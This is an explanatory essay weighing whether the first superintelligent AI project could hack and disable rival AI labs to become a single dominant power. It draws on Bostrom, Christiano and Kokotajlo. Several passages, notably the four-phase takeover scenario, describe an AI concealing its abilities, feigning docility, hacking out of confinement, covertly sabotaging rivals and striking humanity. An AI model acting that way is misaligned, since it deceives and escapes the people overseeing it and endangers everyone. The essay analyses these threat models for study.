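# Hacking rival AI projects as a path to a single dominant power

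## The claim and the terms it uses

Several writers on artificial intelligence expect that the first project to build an AI far more capable than people could permanently end the competition. In their account, its AI breaks into the computers of rival projects and stops their work, leaving one dominant power, which could be the AI itself, the company that built it, or the government that controls it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version, which did not mention hacking, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in a technology such as AI could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he made disabling rival projects an explicit step, and later writers have often supposed that a cyberattack would accomplish it.

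In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale traces this idea to two older ones. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could produce a stronger one and leave humans far behind. The second idea comes from the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but Eisenhower balked at how many people would die. Hacking looks more tempting because an attacker could in principle stop a rival's work without killing anybody.

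### Singletons and decisive advantages

Bostrom introduced the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Even a moral code could be one, if enough people followed it and its followers favoured one another over outsiders. A singleton can contain a great variety of groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton, however, if independent space colonies lay within reach.

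On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every party would rather avoid. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, by whatever route. He also saw the danger that a bad singleton, unlike a badly run state, would have no neighbours to outcompete it or take in people who wanted to leave.

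His other term, *decisive strategic advantage*, means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor in that position could create a singleton. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

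pimpale finds the original definition too broad to judge cases by and proposes a narrower test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of technology stronger than its own, while it carries on developing. Bostrom had kept the ability and the willingness apart. Putting them together means that the same weapon can be decisive for one actor and useless to another: a terrorist group might accept a germ that kills 99% of humanity, and a democracy would not. War is not essential either. A treaty that concentrated AI development in one international project, with strong punishments for countries that defected, would give the project's collective leadership the same advantage.

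The narrower test is more useful for an attack on rival AI projects, since the attack is meant to halt other people's technology. But an AI that had shut down every rival lab would have removed only one class of threat. It would still not be a singleton, because the world's armies would still exist and governments would still collect taxes and hold territory. According to pimpale, an actor that can *permanently* halt its rivals' technological development and their attacks, while its own technology advances, will eventually dominate. Meeting that condition requires much more than wrecking laboratories.

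The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems, companies or states hold power and none can overrule the rest. The Industrial Revolution is a historical example. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, notes that the revolution concentrated power in a few technologically leading nations, but that there were always at least a few of them and they kept each other in check.

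### Frontrunner, lead and takeoff

The frontrunner is the AI project furthest ahead at a given time. The current candidates are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The frontrunner's lead is the time the next project needs to reach the frontrunner's present level. A six-month lead matters little if AI improves slowly in that time, but it may matter a great deal if AI improves very fast.

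That is why arguments about a single winner depend so much on *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes hours to weeks, a moderate one months to a few years, and a slow one years to decades. Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, *Superintelligence 6*, gives slightly different ranges, with minutes to days for a fast takeoff and decades or centuries for a slow one. pimpale expects AI built like today's language models, which need lengthy training, to take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, and calls this slow. Bostrom would call it moderate, so writers who use different labels for takeoff may still expect the same timetable.

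*Crossover* is the point beyond which an AI system's own work, rather than the work of others on it, drives most of its further improvement. Grace illustrates this with Google. Suppose its engineers made web search 10% faster, and its employees spent about 0.5% of their working time searching. The company would save 0.05% of its working time, which would hardly speed up its next improvement. If Google instead ran nearly everything its employees did and improved all of it by 10% at once, its own work would improve by nearly 10%, and the company would have reached crossover. Before that point, a project relies mostly on the rest of the world's progress, as its competitors do.

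### Who would attack

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might attack without anyone ordering it to. Its rivals are any AI systems that could grow strong enough to oppose it. These include whatever its own developer might train next, so the developer is a likely target. The AI would first have to hide its plans or escape the developer's control. It has no cities or voters to protect, but it needs hardware to run on, and people can switch that hardware off.

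A developer might instead order its AI to attack, whether for profit, for power, or out of fear of what a careless competitor might build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, coined the term *pivotal act* for a single action, taken with a powerful AI, that stops all dangerous rival AI projects. A company, however, is subject to a government. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano judged it significantly more likely that governments or others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that such a firm would steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. He was writing about theft of wealth, but a firm that sabotaged its competitors would give its government an even better reason to step in.

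States are the remaining kind of attacker. A state can close or take over projects on its own soil by law, so it needs sabotage only against foreign ones. Its armed forces can discourage reprisals, but it has a population and an economy to lose if reprisals come. States that lag behind also have a motive to attack. As pimpale notes, a country that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has a strong incentive to strike first, by cyberattack or physical force. Such an attack would keep the leader from pulling away, which would tend to preserve a multipolar world.

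These differences affect what the evidence can show. An AI that breaks into a computer system when told to has shown that it has the skill, but not whether it would do so unprompted. A government's record of sabotage is weak evidence of what a company would dare to do.

### What disabling means

Disabling a rival project means stopping or crippling it. The bluntest method is to destroy what the project needs, by erasing files or wrecking equipment, but the victim will usually notice at once and start to rebuild. An attacker can also degrade the project in secret, so that its models come out worse or its experiments mislead the people who run them, and the rival keeps spending money on useless work. That can last longer, but only until somebody finds the fault, and a cautious attacker may have to keep the damage modest to avoid discovery. The most ambitious method is capture, in which the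 attacker takes control of the rival's systems and uses them for its own ends. This strengthens the attacker while weakening the rival, but the owner of the building that houses the machines can still cut the power.

Most of this works only while it stays secret. pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which an actor can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which others could neutralise if they knew about them. Nuclear weapons are a public capability, and threatening to use them can make an opponent back down. A hidden way into a rival's network is covert, because the rival would close it if they found out about it. An actor can hardly use a covert capability as a threat, so they have to use the capability itself to get any benefit from it.

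Theft differs from all of these because the thief copies the rival's work and leaves the rival running with everything it had before. Copying helps a laggard far more than the frontrunner, which has little to gain from weaker systems. Successful theft therefore tends to shorten leads and spread capability more widely, which makes a single winner less likely. A case of theft does show that an intruder got in, which is also necessary for destroying or corrupting something by hacking. It doesn't show whether the intruder could have done lasting harm.

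How long the damage lasts depends on which part of an AI project the attacker hits. The trained model is stored as *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. (RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights on five levels, from resisting amateurs to resisting the top-priority operations of the most capable states.) A project also has training data, the code and methods that produced the model, specialised chips in data centres that need a very large supply of electricity, and staff, who know some methods that aren't recorded anywhere. An intrusion can erase or alter files and halt machines, but it can't destroy a data centre or its power supply without causing physical damage, and it can't delete what researchers know. If an attacker erased every copy of a lab's weights, the lab would still have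 its chips and a team that had already built the model once. Erasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, is hopeless because copies exist beyond the developer's reach.

### What the claim turns on

Christiano argues in his comment that a decisive advantage depends on change that is both rapid and unexpected. His example is a company with 0.01% of the world's resources that finds itself with 90% after a sudden reassessment of what those resources are worth. He thinks a slow change would not matter much and an abrupt one is not too likely. But pimpale argues that an actor that could win with near certainty has reason to use the first workable opportunity, because waiting gives competitors time to catch up. A frontrunner may therefore be tempted to act while its lead is still small.

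The attacker has to reach every rival strong enough to keep the world multipolar on its own. It might miss a government programme it does not know about, or fail to get into a lab that keeps its important systems off the internet. Each additional project near the front requires another successful intrusion, and if the victims talk to one another, the intrusions have to succeed at about the same time.

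The damage from an attack has to last only until the frontrunner has put itself out of reach. Suppose the frontrunner is six months ahead of a rival, and its attack forces that rival to spend four months rebuilding. The rival then needs ten months to reach the frontrunner's present level. If the frontrunner can make itself unassailable in eight months, temporary damage is enough. If it needs a year and a half, it has to attack again, and the rival will now be on guard. The delay has to be long enough for every rival, so the result depends on the one that recovers fastest.

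People tend to underrate how well rivals can recover from an attack. In the discussion under Grace's notes, readers argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atomic bombs. One doubted it because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a very large part of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942. New projects could also start after the old ones were gone, so the winner would have to keep watch. Another reader imagined a singleton dealing with new projects quietly, either by sabotaging a dangerous one or, if it had a large enough lead in hardware, by letting the project finish and containing the AI it produced.

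According to pimpale, nuclear deterrence requires leaders who are able and willing to order a second strike, weapons that survive the first, and an attacker who cares about being punished. To gain a decisive advantage, an attacker has to remove at least one of these conditions. Hacking an AI lab removes none of them, since the victim's government keeps its leaders and its missiles. The attacker might still escape retaliation if nobody could tell who was responsible, or if it were an AI that did not care about the cities under threat, though even such an AI would have to worry about the data centres it ran on.

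## Bostrom's argument that the first superintelligence would disable its rivals

Bostrom wrote about a singleton, a single dominant power, more than a decade before he mentioned disabling its competitors. *What is a Singleton?* grew out of informal remarks that he published in 2002. Human groups have grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and Bostrom thought this trend pointed towards a singleton. One plausible route was a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule. The leader could then hold others back, "especially in technological areas essential for its security". That is a narrower aim than stopping all their work, and Bostrom didn't explain how the leader would do it. He expected better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form and thought it might then last for ever, although wider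 use of cryptography could get in the way. He also warned that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky if its opponents had significant power of their own.

Yudkowsky emphasised speed. According to pimpale, he was popularising the danger of superintelligence as early as 2001, and he thought that an AI that kept improving itself might take off in days or even hours. On that timetable, a competitor one month behind would still be working on an ordinary AI when the leader's system was already too far ahead to catch. The leader would therefore never face another superintelligence and would only have to keep new ones from appearing. Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act makes preventing them a deliberate step by the AI's developers.

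### The argument in premises

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) combined the two ideas, arguing that a quick takeoff produces the lead and that the leader uses it to suppress everyone else. His argument is spread over several chapters, and its steps are roughly as follows.

1. Once an AI reaches human level, it will probably become superintelligent quickly, in anything from minutes to a few years.
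2. Projects competing to develop an important technology are usually a few months to a few years apart.
3. The first project to complete its takeoff will therefore probably be far enough ahead to have a decisive strategic advantage.
4. A project with that advantage can disable the competing projects and form a singleton.
5. A superintelligent AI in that position would probably do so, even where a human organisation might hold back.

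Bostrom's argument implies that the first superintelligence would probably make its lead permanent. He argues at length about how fast AI would improve, how far ahead the leader would be and what would motivate it, but says very little about how it would disable its rivals. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to dominate the world, and anyone with that much power could also shut down a laboratory. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the first superintelligence would have such an advantage.

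### Takeoff speed and the gap between projects

Bostrom concedes that history offers no precedent for a fast takeoff. The nearest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. His reasons for expecting something quicker are theoretical, and he sums them up in a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

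*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and *recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance may fall once a machine matches people. One of his examples is whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. Making the first emulation might take a hall full of scanning machines, but improving it afterwards would be mostly programming. Optimization power would rise sharply after crossover because the AI's own work would add to it, and each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next. Nobody has measured either quantity for a system of this kind, so the formula can't be used to predict a date or a duration.

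Bostrom used twentieth-century examples to gauge the gap between competitors. His table covers six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important, though he calls these gaps very approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
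| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom seems to measure the fusion bomb gap to a Soviet test in 1955, which he counts as the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb. He says in a note that such gaps depend on what one accepts as an equivalent capability. Much older gaps were far longer. China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans took more than a millennium to learn how to make porcelain.

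All six cases are government programmes that needed large physical equipment. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be closer to AI, such as public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. He expected spying and globalisation to shorten the gaps but not eliminate them. A rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

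Bostrom compares the gaps between projects with the speed of takeoff and concludes that two projects would almost certainly not go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several probably would go through a slow takeoff at the same time. In a moderate takeoff, either could happen. Even if two takeoffs overlap, the leader may still win. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, which far exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. One project starts six months before the next, so when it finishes, its rival is six months into takeoff and three months short of crossover. Bostrom says the leader could then turn its lead into permanent control "by disabling the competing projects and establishing a singleton".

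Bostrom's example is sensitive to the six-month lead he assumes, and three of the six gaps in his table are shorter than that. With a one-month lead, as in human spaceflight, the rival would be two months past crossover when the leader finished, and would match it a month later. The leader would have only weeks to disable an AI that was already improving itself very fast.

### How much of the disabling step is hacking

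Chapter 5 mentions attacking competitors in one other place, where it suggests that a leader far enough ahead might be able to stop leaks from its own research or sabotage other people's. Neither passage mentions computers. The only concrete methods the chapter gives for dealing with a foreign project are ones states might use. They might obtain it by espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest, or destroy it if they couldn't obtain it.

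Bostrom introduces hacking in chapter 6 as one of six *superpowers* that a superintelligence might have, along with intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity. He says an AI could use hacking to take over computing resources through the internet, break out of a computer on which its developers had confined it, steal money, or hijack infrastructure and military robots. He doesn't list disabling rival AI projects among these uses. An AI that could hijack infrastructure could presumably also cut off a laboratory's electricity, but Bostrom doesn't say so.

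He then describes a four-phase scenario in which an AI takes over the world. The scenario starts with a superintelligence that wants power "in a world in which it has as yet no peers", so the most dangerous kind of rival does not yet exist.

1. *Pre-criticality*: researchers build a *seed AI*, a system that can improve its own intelligence, though at first they do most of the work.
2. *Recursive self-improvement*: the AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI. It improves explosively and acquires all six superpowers.
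3. *Covert preparation*: the AI makes a long-term plan, conceals how capable it is and may pretend to be docile. It might hack its way out of confinement, spread over the internet to gain hardware, or take control of robots and automated laboratories. Persuading or paying people could serve some of the same purposes.
4. *Overt implementation*: the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It may begin with a strike that kills humanity and eliminates any automatic systems capable of opposing it intelligently.

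Bostrom's scenario comes closest to an attack on rival AIs in its last phase, when the AI strikes with an advanced weapon it has developed and deployed in secret. He also mentions breaking into human-made weapon systems, but thinks this might be needlessly slow. He allows that better cybersecurity could make an AI's rise harder, but doubts that it matters how networked the world is, since one human accomplice would probably be enough for a superintelligence to get started.

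Bostrom doesn't say that any of the disabling would be done by hacking. At most, he describes a skill that an attacker could use for it. Readers soon connected hacking to disabling rivals in the discussion of chapter 5 under Grace's notes. One reader compared computer networks to the peoples of the Americas, who had no immunity to European diseases. In this comparison, networks could withstand amateurs and standard attacks, but not attacks that an intelligence agency or an AI had tailored to them. The discussion also raised the fear that an agency's AI might use the agency's own hacking methods to destroy every competing project.

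In this version, the attacker needs much less capability. An AI could be excellent at hacking long before it could invent a weapon that nobody else understood, so the attack could come early in a takeoff, or even before it. But at that stage the victims would not be far behind and might have capable AI systems defending them, and the attacker would lack the overwhelming superiority on which Bostrom based his conclusion. Evidence that AI systems are good at hacking therefore supports the newer claim more than Bostrom's.

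### Why an AI would use an advantage that people might not

Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organisation with the power to take over the world might decide against it, and argues that these reasons might not restrain an AI.

People and governments usually get less satisfaction from each additional gain. Bostrom observes that a state wouldn't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. The gamble breaks even on average, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the state's satisfaction grew with the square root of its territory, it would want a chance of at least 32%, because 0.32 × √10 is about 1. An AI that wanted as much territory as possible would accept any chance over 10%. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. If the function is bounded, it has a maximum, and an agent already close to that maximum has almost nothing to gain from ruling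 the world. Bostrom points out that an AI's utility function need not be bounded. In a comment on Grace's notes, one reader applied this to the Cold War. They thought the United States would probably have refused an even bet between global dominance and destruction, but an AI thinking about the resources of the whole reachable universe might take it.

Many people don't try to maximise anything. Some settle for an outcome that is good enough, which economists call satisficing, and some refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Others follow the role they think they have, such as honest official. An AI might have no such habits. Uncertainty also discourages people from drastic, irreversible steps, because even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. A superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly and hesitate less.

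Conspirators within a group also can't trust one another. In Bostrom's illustration, 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40. Nothing then stops 35 of the 60 from excluding the other 25, or 20 of those 35 from excluding the other 15. Each of the original 100 can foresee this, so each has good reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that acts as a single agent doesn't have this problem.

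These points show that an AI could lack human restraint, and Bostrom hedges them with "might" and "need not". Whether a particular AI lacks it depends on how its developers built it. The point about factions is also weaker if people control the AI. Bostrom says in a note that those people may then face the problem of factions themselves, though new ways of making binding commitments might solve it. A company planning to attack its competitors would have executives, engineers and directors who could each object or go to the police. The argument from motive is therefore strongest for an AI that acts on its own.

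### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom tested whether an advantage would lead to a singleton by considering a case he called vaguely analogous. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Then and for some time afterwards, it may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. In theory, it could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Such a plan resembles an attack on rival AI projects because it would have aimed to stop a competitor from acquiring the decisive technology.

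Some prominent people did argue for it. For a few years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, seems to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Bostrom cautions that von Neumann may have said this partly to impress anti-communist officials, and that nobody can know whether he would have ordered an attack.

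In 1946 the American government proposed a gentler approach, the Baruch Plan. The United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes in nuclear matters, so that none could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would be easily outvoted and rejected the plan.

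Bostrom thinks the United States held back mainly because conquering the world by nuclear war, even during its monopoly, would have taken an almost unthinkable toll in lives and money and had moral and political drawbacks. But the United States may also have been unable to do it. The commenter on Grace's notes who recalled the Soviet recovery from the German invasion also pointed out that the Americans would have had to use bombers, since there were no intercontinental missiles, that Soviet air defences were good, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that the United States was a large fraction of the world. A small group inside it would have found it hard to take over the same way.

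The American nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence about AI. If American leaders lacked only the will to use their power, a more ruthless AI in a similar position might have acted, but ruthlessness would not have helped if they lacked the power itself. The case does show that a 49-month lead in a decisive weapon can pass without producing a singleton, and that the laggard can use the time to catch up, partly by spying.

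Bostrom replies that a greater technological lead would reduce the drawbacks of a first strike. He imagines a nation that could disarm all others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and hardly anything damaged, and says that a first strike would then be much more tempting. A cyberattack on AI laboratories seems similar on a smaller scale, except that it would leave the victims' governments armed.

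### Would an AI want its rivals gone?

Bostrom's argument rests on what he calls *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them if it continues to exist, keeps its goal, and has more computers. Bostrom concludes that such an AI would in many situations have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. A second superintelligence with a different goal is such a threat and also competes for the same resources, so the first could have a reason to disable it without any malice.

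Some readers of the book thought this argument portrayed AI as selfish. One of them expected AI systems to be more altruistic than people, because they would remember how others had treated them and reward good behaviour more reliably. Another reader answered that an AI with entirely benevolent goals would also want to stay in control, since control would help it prevent murder or the destruction of society. That seems right, because a kind AI that expected a careless competitor to kill everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. The same reasoning is behind the idea of a pivotal act.

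But an AI threatened by a rival does not always have reason to destroy it. Bostrom points out that an AI with limited wants could prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a fight that might leave it with nothing. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested in 2007 that many AI systems and people could live under a constitution, with AI systems watching one another and each having an interest in stopping lawbreakers. Bostrom also considers treaties, and sees enforcement as an obstacle. An agency strong enough to enforce a treaty against superintelligent signatories would in effect be a singleton. If he is right, bargaining could still produce a single power, but without anyone having to disable a rival.

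An AI also might not see every other system as a rival. Bostrom describes one that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its programmers to build a successor with a similar goal. Such an AI would have little reason to sabotage its own developer's next model, though it might still want to stop a competitor from building an AI with different aims.

Bostrom argues that an AI that intends to attack would cooperate while it was weak, since an early attack would fail and reveal its intention. He calls the later change of behaviour the *treacherous turn*. This makes the claim about motive hard to test, because an AI that is waiting to attack may behave the same way as one with no such intention.

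### Rivals it does not know about

An attacker has to find its targets. Bostrom discusses this problem for governments monitoring AI research, and he thinks they could identify most of the capable researchers through publications, conferences and degrees. Secret projects would be harder to find because an ordinary software company could serve as a front, and only skilled people reading its code would discover what it was really building. He also wrote that AI research needed no more than a personal computer. Today's frontier models need data centres, which are much easier to spot, but an attacker who located one still wouldn't know what was running inside it or whether a copy existed somewhere else.

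Uncertainty about hidden rivals also affects an AI's motive to attack. An AI that knew it was alone could calculate its chances, but if another superintelligence might already exist, an open attack could provoke it or reveal the attacker. The AI might prefer to stay quiet, look for allies, or strike sooner in case the other was planning to. Bostrom doesn't choose between these options. He says that strategic considerations that "we do not currently fully understand" complicate the usual instrumental reasons for an AI in this position, and may be important qualifications to his thesis.

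A winner that wanted to keep everyone else from starting again would still have to find hidden projects. Digital minds working on a new AI might leave little physical trace, and encryption could hide their work from investigators. Bostrom raises this as a difficulty for treaties, but it applies equally to a winner.

### Does superintelligence bring a decisive advantage?

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014) quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputed the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in mental ability gave humans their dominant position on Earth. Davis answered that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity had occurred before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom had compared people facing a superintelligence to mice facing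 a human, but Davis suggested that the superintelligence might be more like an elephant facing a mouse. In a comment on Grace's notes, one reader argued that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people now but far less powerful, and attributed the difference to accumulated knowledge and tools.

Bostrom's partial answer is that a superintelligence could learn what people have already written down, so it would not need to repeat 20,000 years of history. It would also need very little physical power at first. He argues that any patient agent with modest abilities and *no intelligent opposition* could eventually develop every technology it wanted. He thinks humanity already has such abilities but is not united, and is not patient or careful enough about threats to its survival. He concedes in a note that a superintelligence might still need laboratories for experiments that computer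 modelling can't replace.

That reply works for a superintelligence that is alone, but it doesn't help much against competitors, because the outcome of a conflict depends on relative strength. Bostrom recognises this and defines his superpowers by comparison with other agents. For technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification, the AI must substantially exceed the rest of civilisation combined. He infers from his definitions that only one agent at a time can hold any given superpower. For hacking, however, he requires only that the AI's skill be high compared with that of others, such as computer security experts. Two AI systems could both be far better than any human expert and still be evenly matched. A laboratory with its own capable AI would then be much harder to disable than one that relied on people.

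Readers commenting on Grace's notes offered the Spanish conquest of the Americas as a case where a small group with better technology twice defeated empires of millions. Others objected that the Spanish won in large part because of smallpox and similar diseases, and that large numbers of local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote about how large a lead an AI project would need, replied in the same thread that an AI could also have human allies and might set existing factions against each other. His reply makes a takeover by a small force more plausible, but through political means, with hacking a rival's computers as at most one part of it.

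Bostrom thinks one project could still become dominant later even if none did during the takeoff. If two projects completed the takeoff a few days apart, neither might be dominant, but research might then be thousands or millions of times faster than human research. A further breakthrough in AI or weapons might take only hours or minutes, so a lead of a few days could become decisive. The lead would not gain this importance if spying and copying had sped up as much as research.

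Bostrom adds that attacking would be less dangerous for digital minds, because they could restore themselves from backups even if a counterattack destroyed nine-tenths of them. Any victim that kept copies of its work in several places would have the same protection.

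## How large a lead, how many rivals

An attack that stops every competitor creates a singleton only if the frontrunner gets too far ahead to catch before they recover. Otherwise, the attack only delays them. The result depends on how far ahead the frontrunner is when it attacks, how many rivals it has to stop, and how long each stays stopped. Bostrom expected the lead to come from a quick takeoff. Christiano doubts that anyone will be far enough ahead.

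### Christiano's case for short leads

Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before the most powerful ones arrive, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. If he is right, no project will jump from an ordinary product to an overwhelming one while its rivals make no progress. Several of them will already be using a slightly worse version.

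Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, several times faster than it grows now. A slow takeoff in his sense would feel very fast to anyone living through it, and would probably be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

He thinks the argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The atomic bomb shows that a technology can arrive abruptly, but it is also the example people most often use to imagine a decisive lead, so they may be generalising from the least typical case.

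Christiano thinks the best argument against his position is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A modest change in the brain turned an animal with little influence into one that dominates the planet, so AI might make a similar jump. He answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being good at science or at working in large groups, whereas developers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. He therefore expects that even the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be a valuable product.

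The same reasoning applies to hacking. Before any AI could break into all the leading labs, weaker ones could presumably break into some of them, or into banks and hospitals. Defenders would learn from those attacks and would have AI systems of their own. Christiano thinks that even the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018, but that the world will have changed by the time such an AI exists.

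Christiano also doubted that a small project could outgrow everyone else. In the discussion under Katja Grace's notes, a reader argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world if it could take over a well-chosen part of it. Christiano replied that a 10,000-fold rise in the team's productivity would still leave it with only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Rival AI labs are a much smaller target than the world economy, so the reader's point makes it more plausible that a project could disable them. It does less to show that the project could become a singleton, because disabling the labs would leave the world's militaries in place.

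A slow takeoff also gives developers time to sell what they have made. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected a commercial developer to license copies of its AI for many uses while competitors' systems caught up. They thought a highly multipolar world was the more likely result.

### Kokotajlo's reply

In his 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument and assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave a chance of 30% or more that a single project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive advantage. He expected some projects with that ability not to use it.

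Kokotajlo starts with how large a lead would have been decisive in the past. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He applied the same rating scale to war and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

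If 30 years was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian, and nobody can test how Germany would have fared against the world of 1910. His examples are also all states. A state 30 years ahead has better factories, ships and guns, but an AI company with the same lead in its own field is still inside a country it doesn't control.

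He then had to explain how one project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He used a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use all the public ideas plus its own private ones. The project with the biggest private hoard can therefore use the most ideas, even if it makes only a small share of the discoveries.

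Suppose, for illustration, that the leader finds 12 ideas a year and keeps them all secret, while nine other projects each find 10 and publish them all. After three years, each of the nine has the 270 public ideas, and the leader has those plus its own 36. The nine have together discovered more than seven times as much as the leader, but at their combined rate of 90 ideas a year they would still need nearly five months to find another 36. By Kokotajlo's reckoning, a lead of that length could be enough.

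The leader has to keep its secrets for this to work. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain's laws failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought secrets leaked much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project.

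The leader also has to pay for its research without selling its best work. Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies can go years without a profit, and that DeepMind was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year at the time. Going without a profit may be harder in a booming economy. If everyone else is growing rich by selling AI, an investor who could fund the leading project one year may be too poor to fund it the next. A project can reduce the problem by selling access to its AI while keeping its methods secret, and a government can avoid it by funding a secret project from taxes.

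Kokotajlo sketched a future in which the leading companies stop publishing and the frontrunner's one-year lead narrows to six months halfway through takeoff. He wrote that those six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of the 30 years he considered decisive.

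### Why the lead shrinks by itself

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later acknowledged a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone works ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of months ahead. In the example above, the other projects would then find 900 ideas a year, and the leader's 36 extra ideas would be worth about two weeks.

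He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project hoards everything, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, most of its acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

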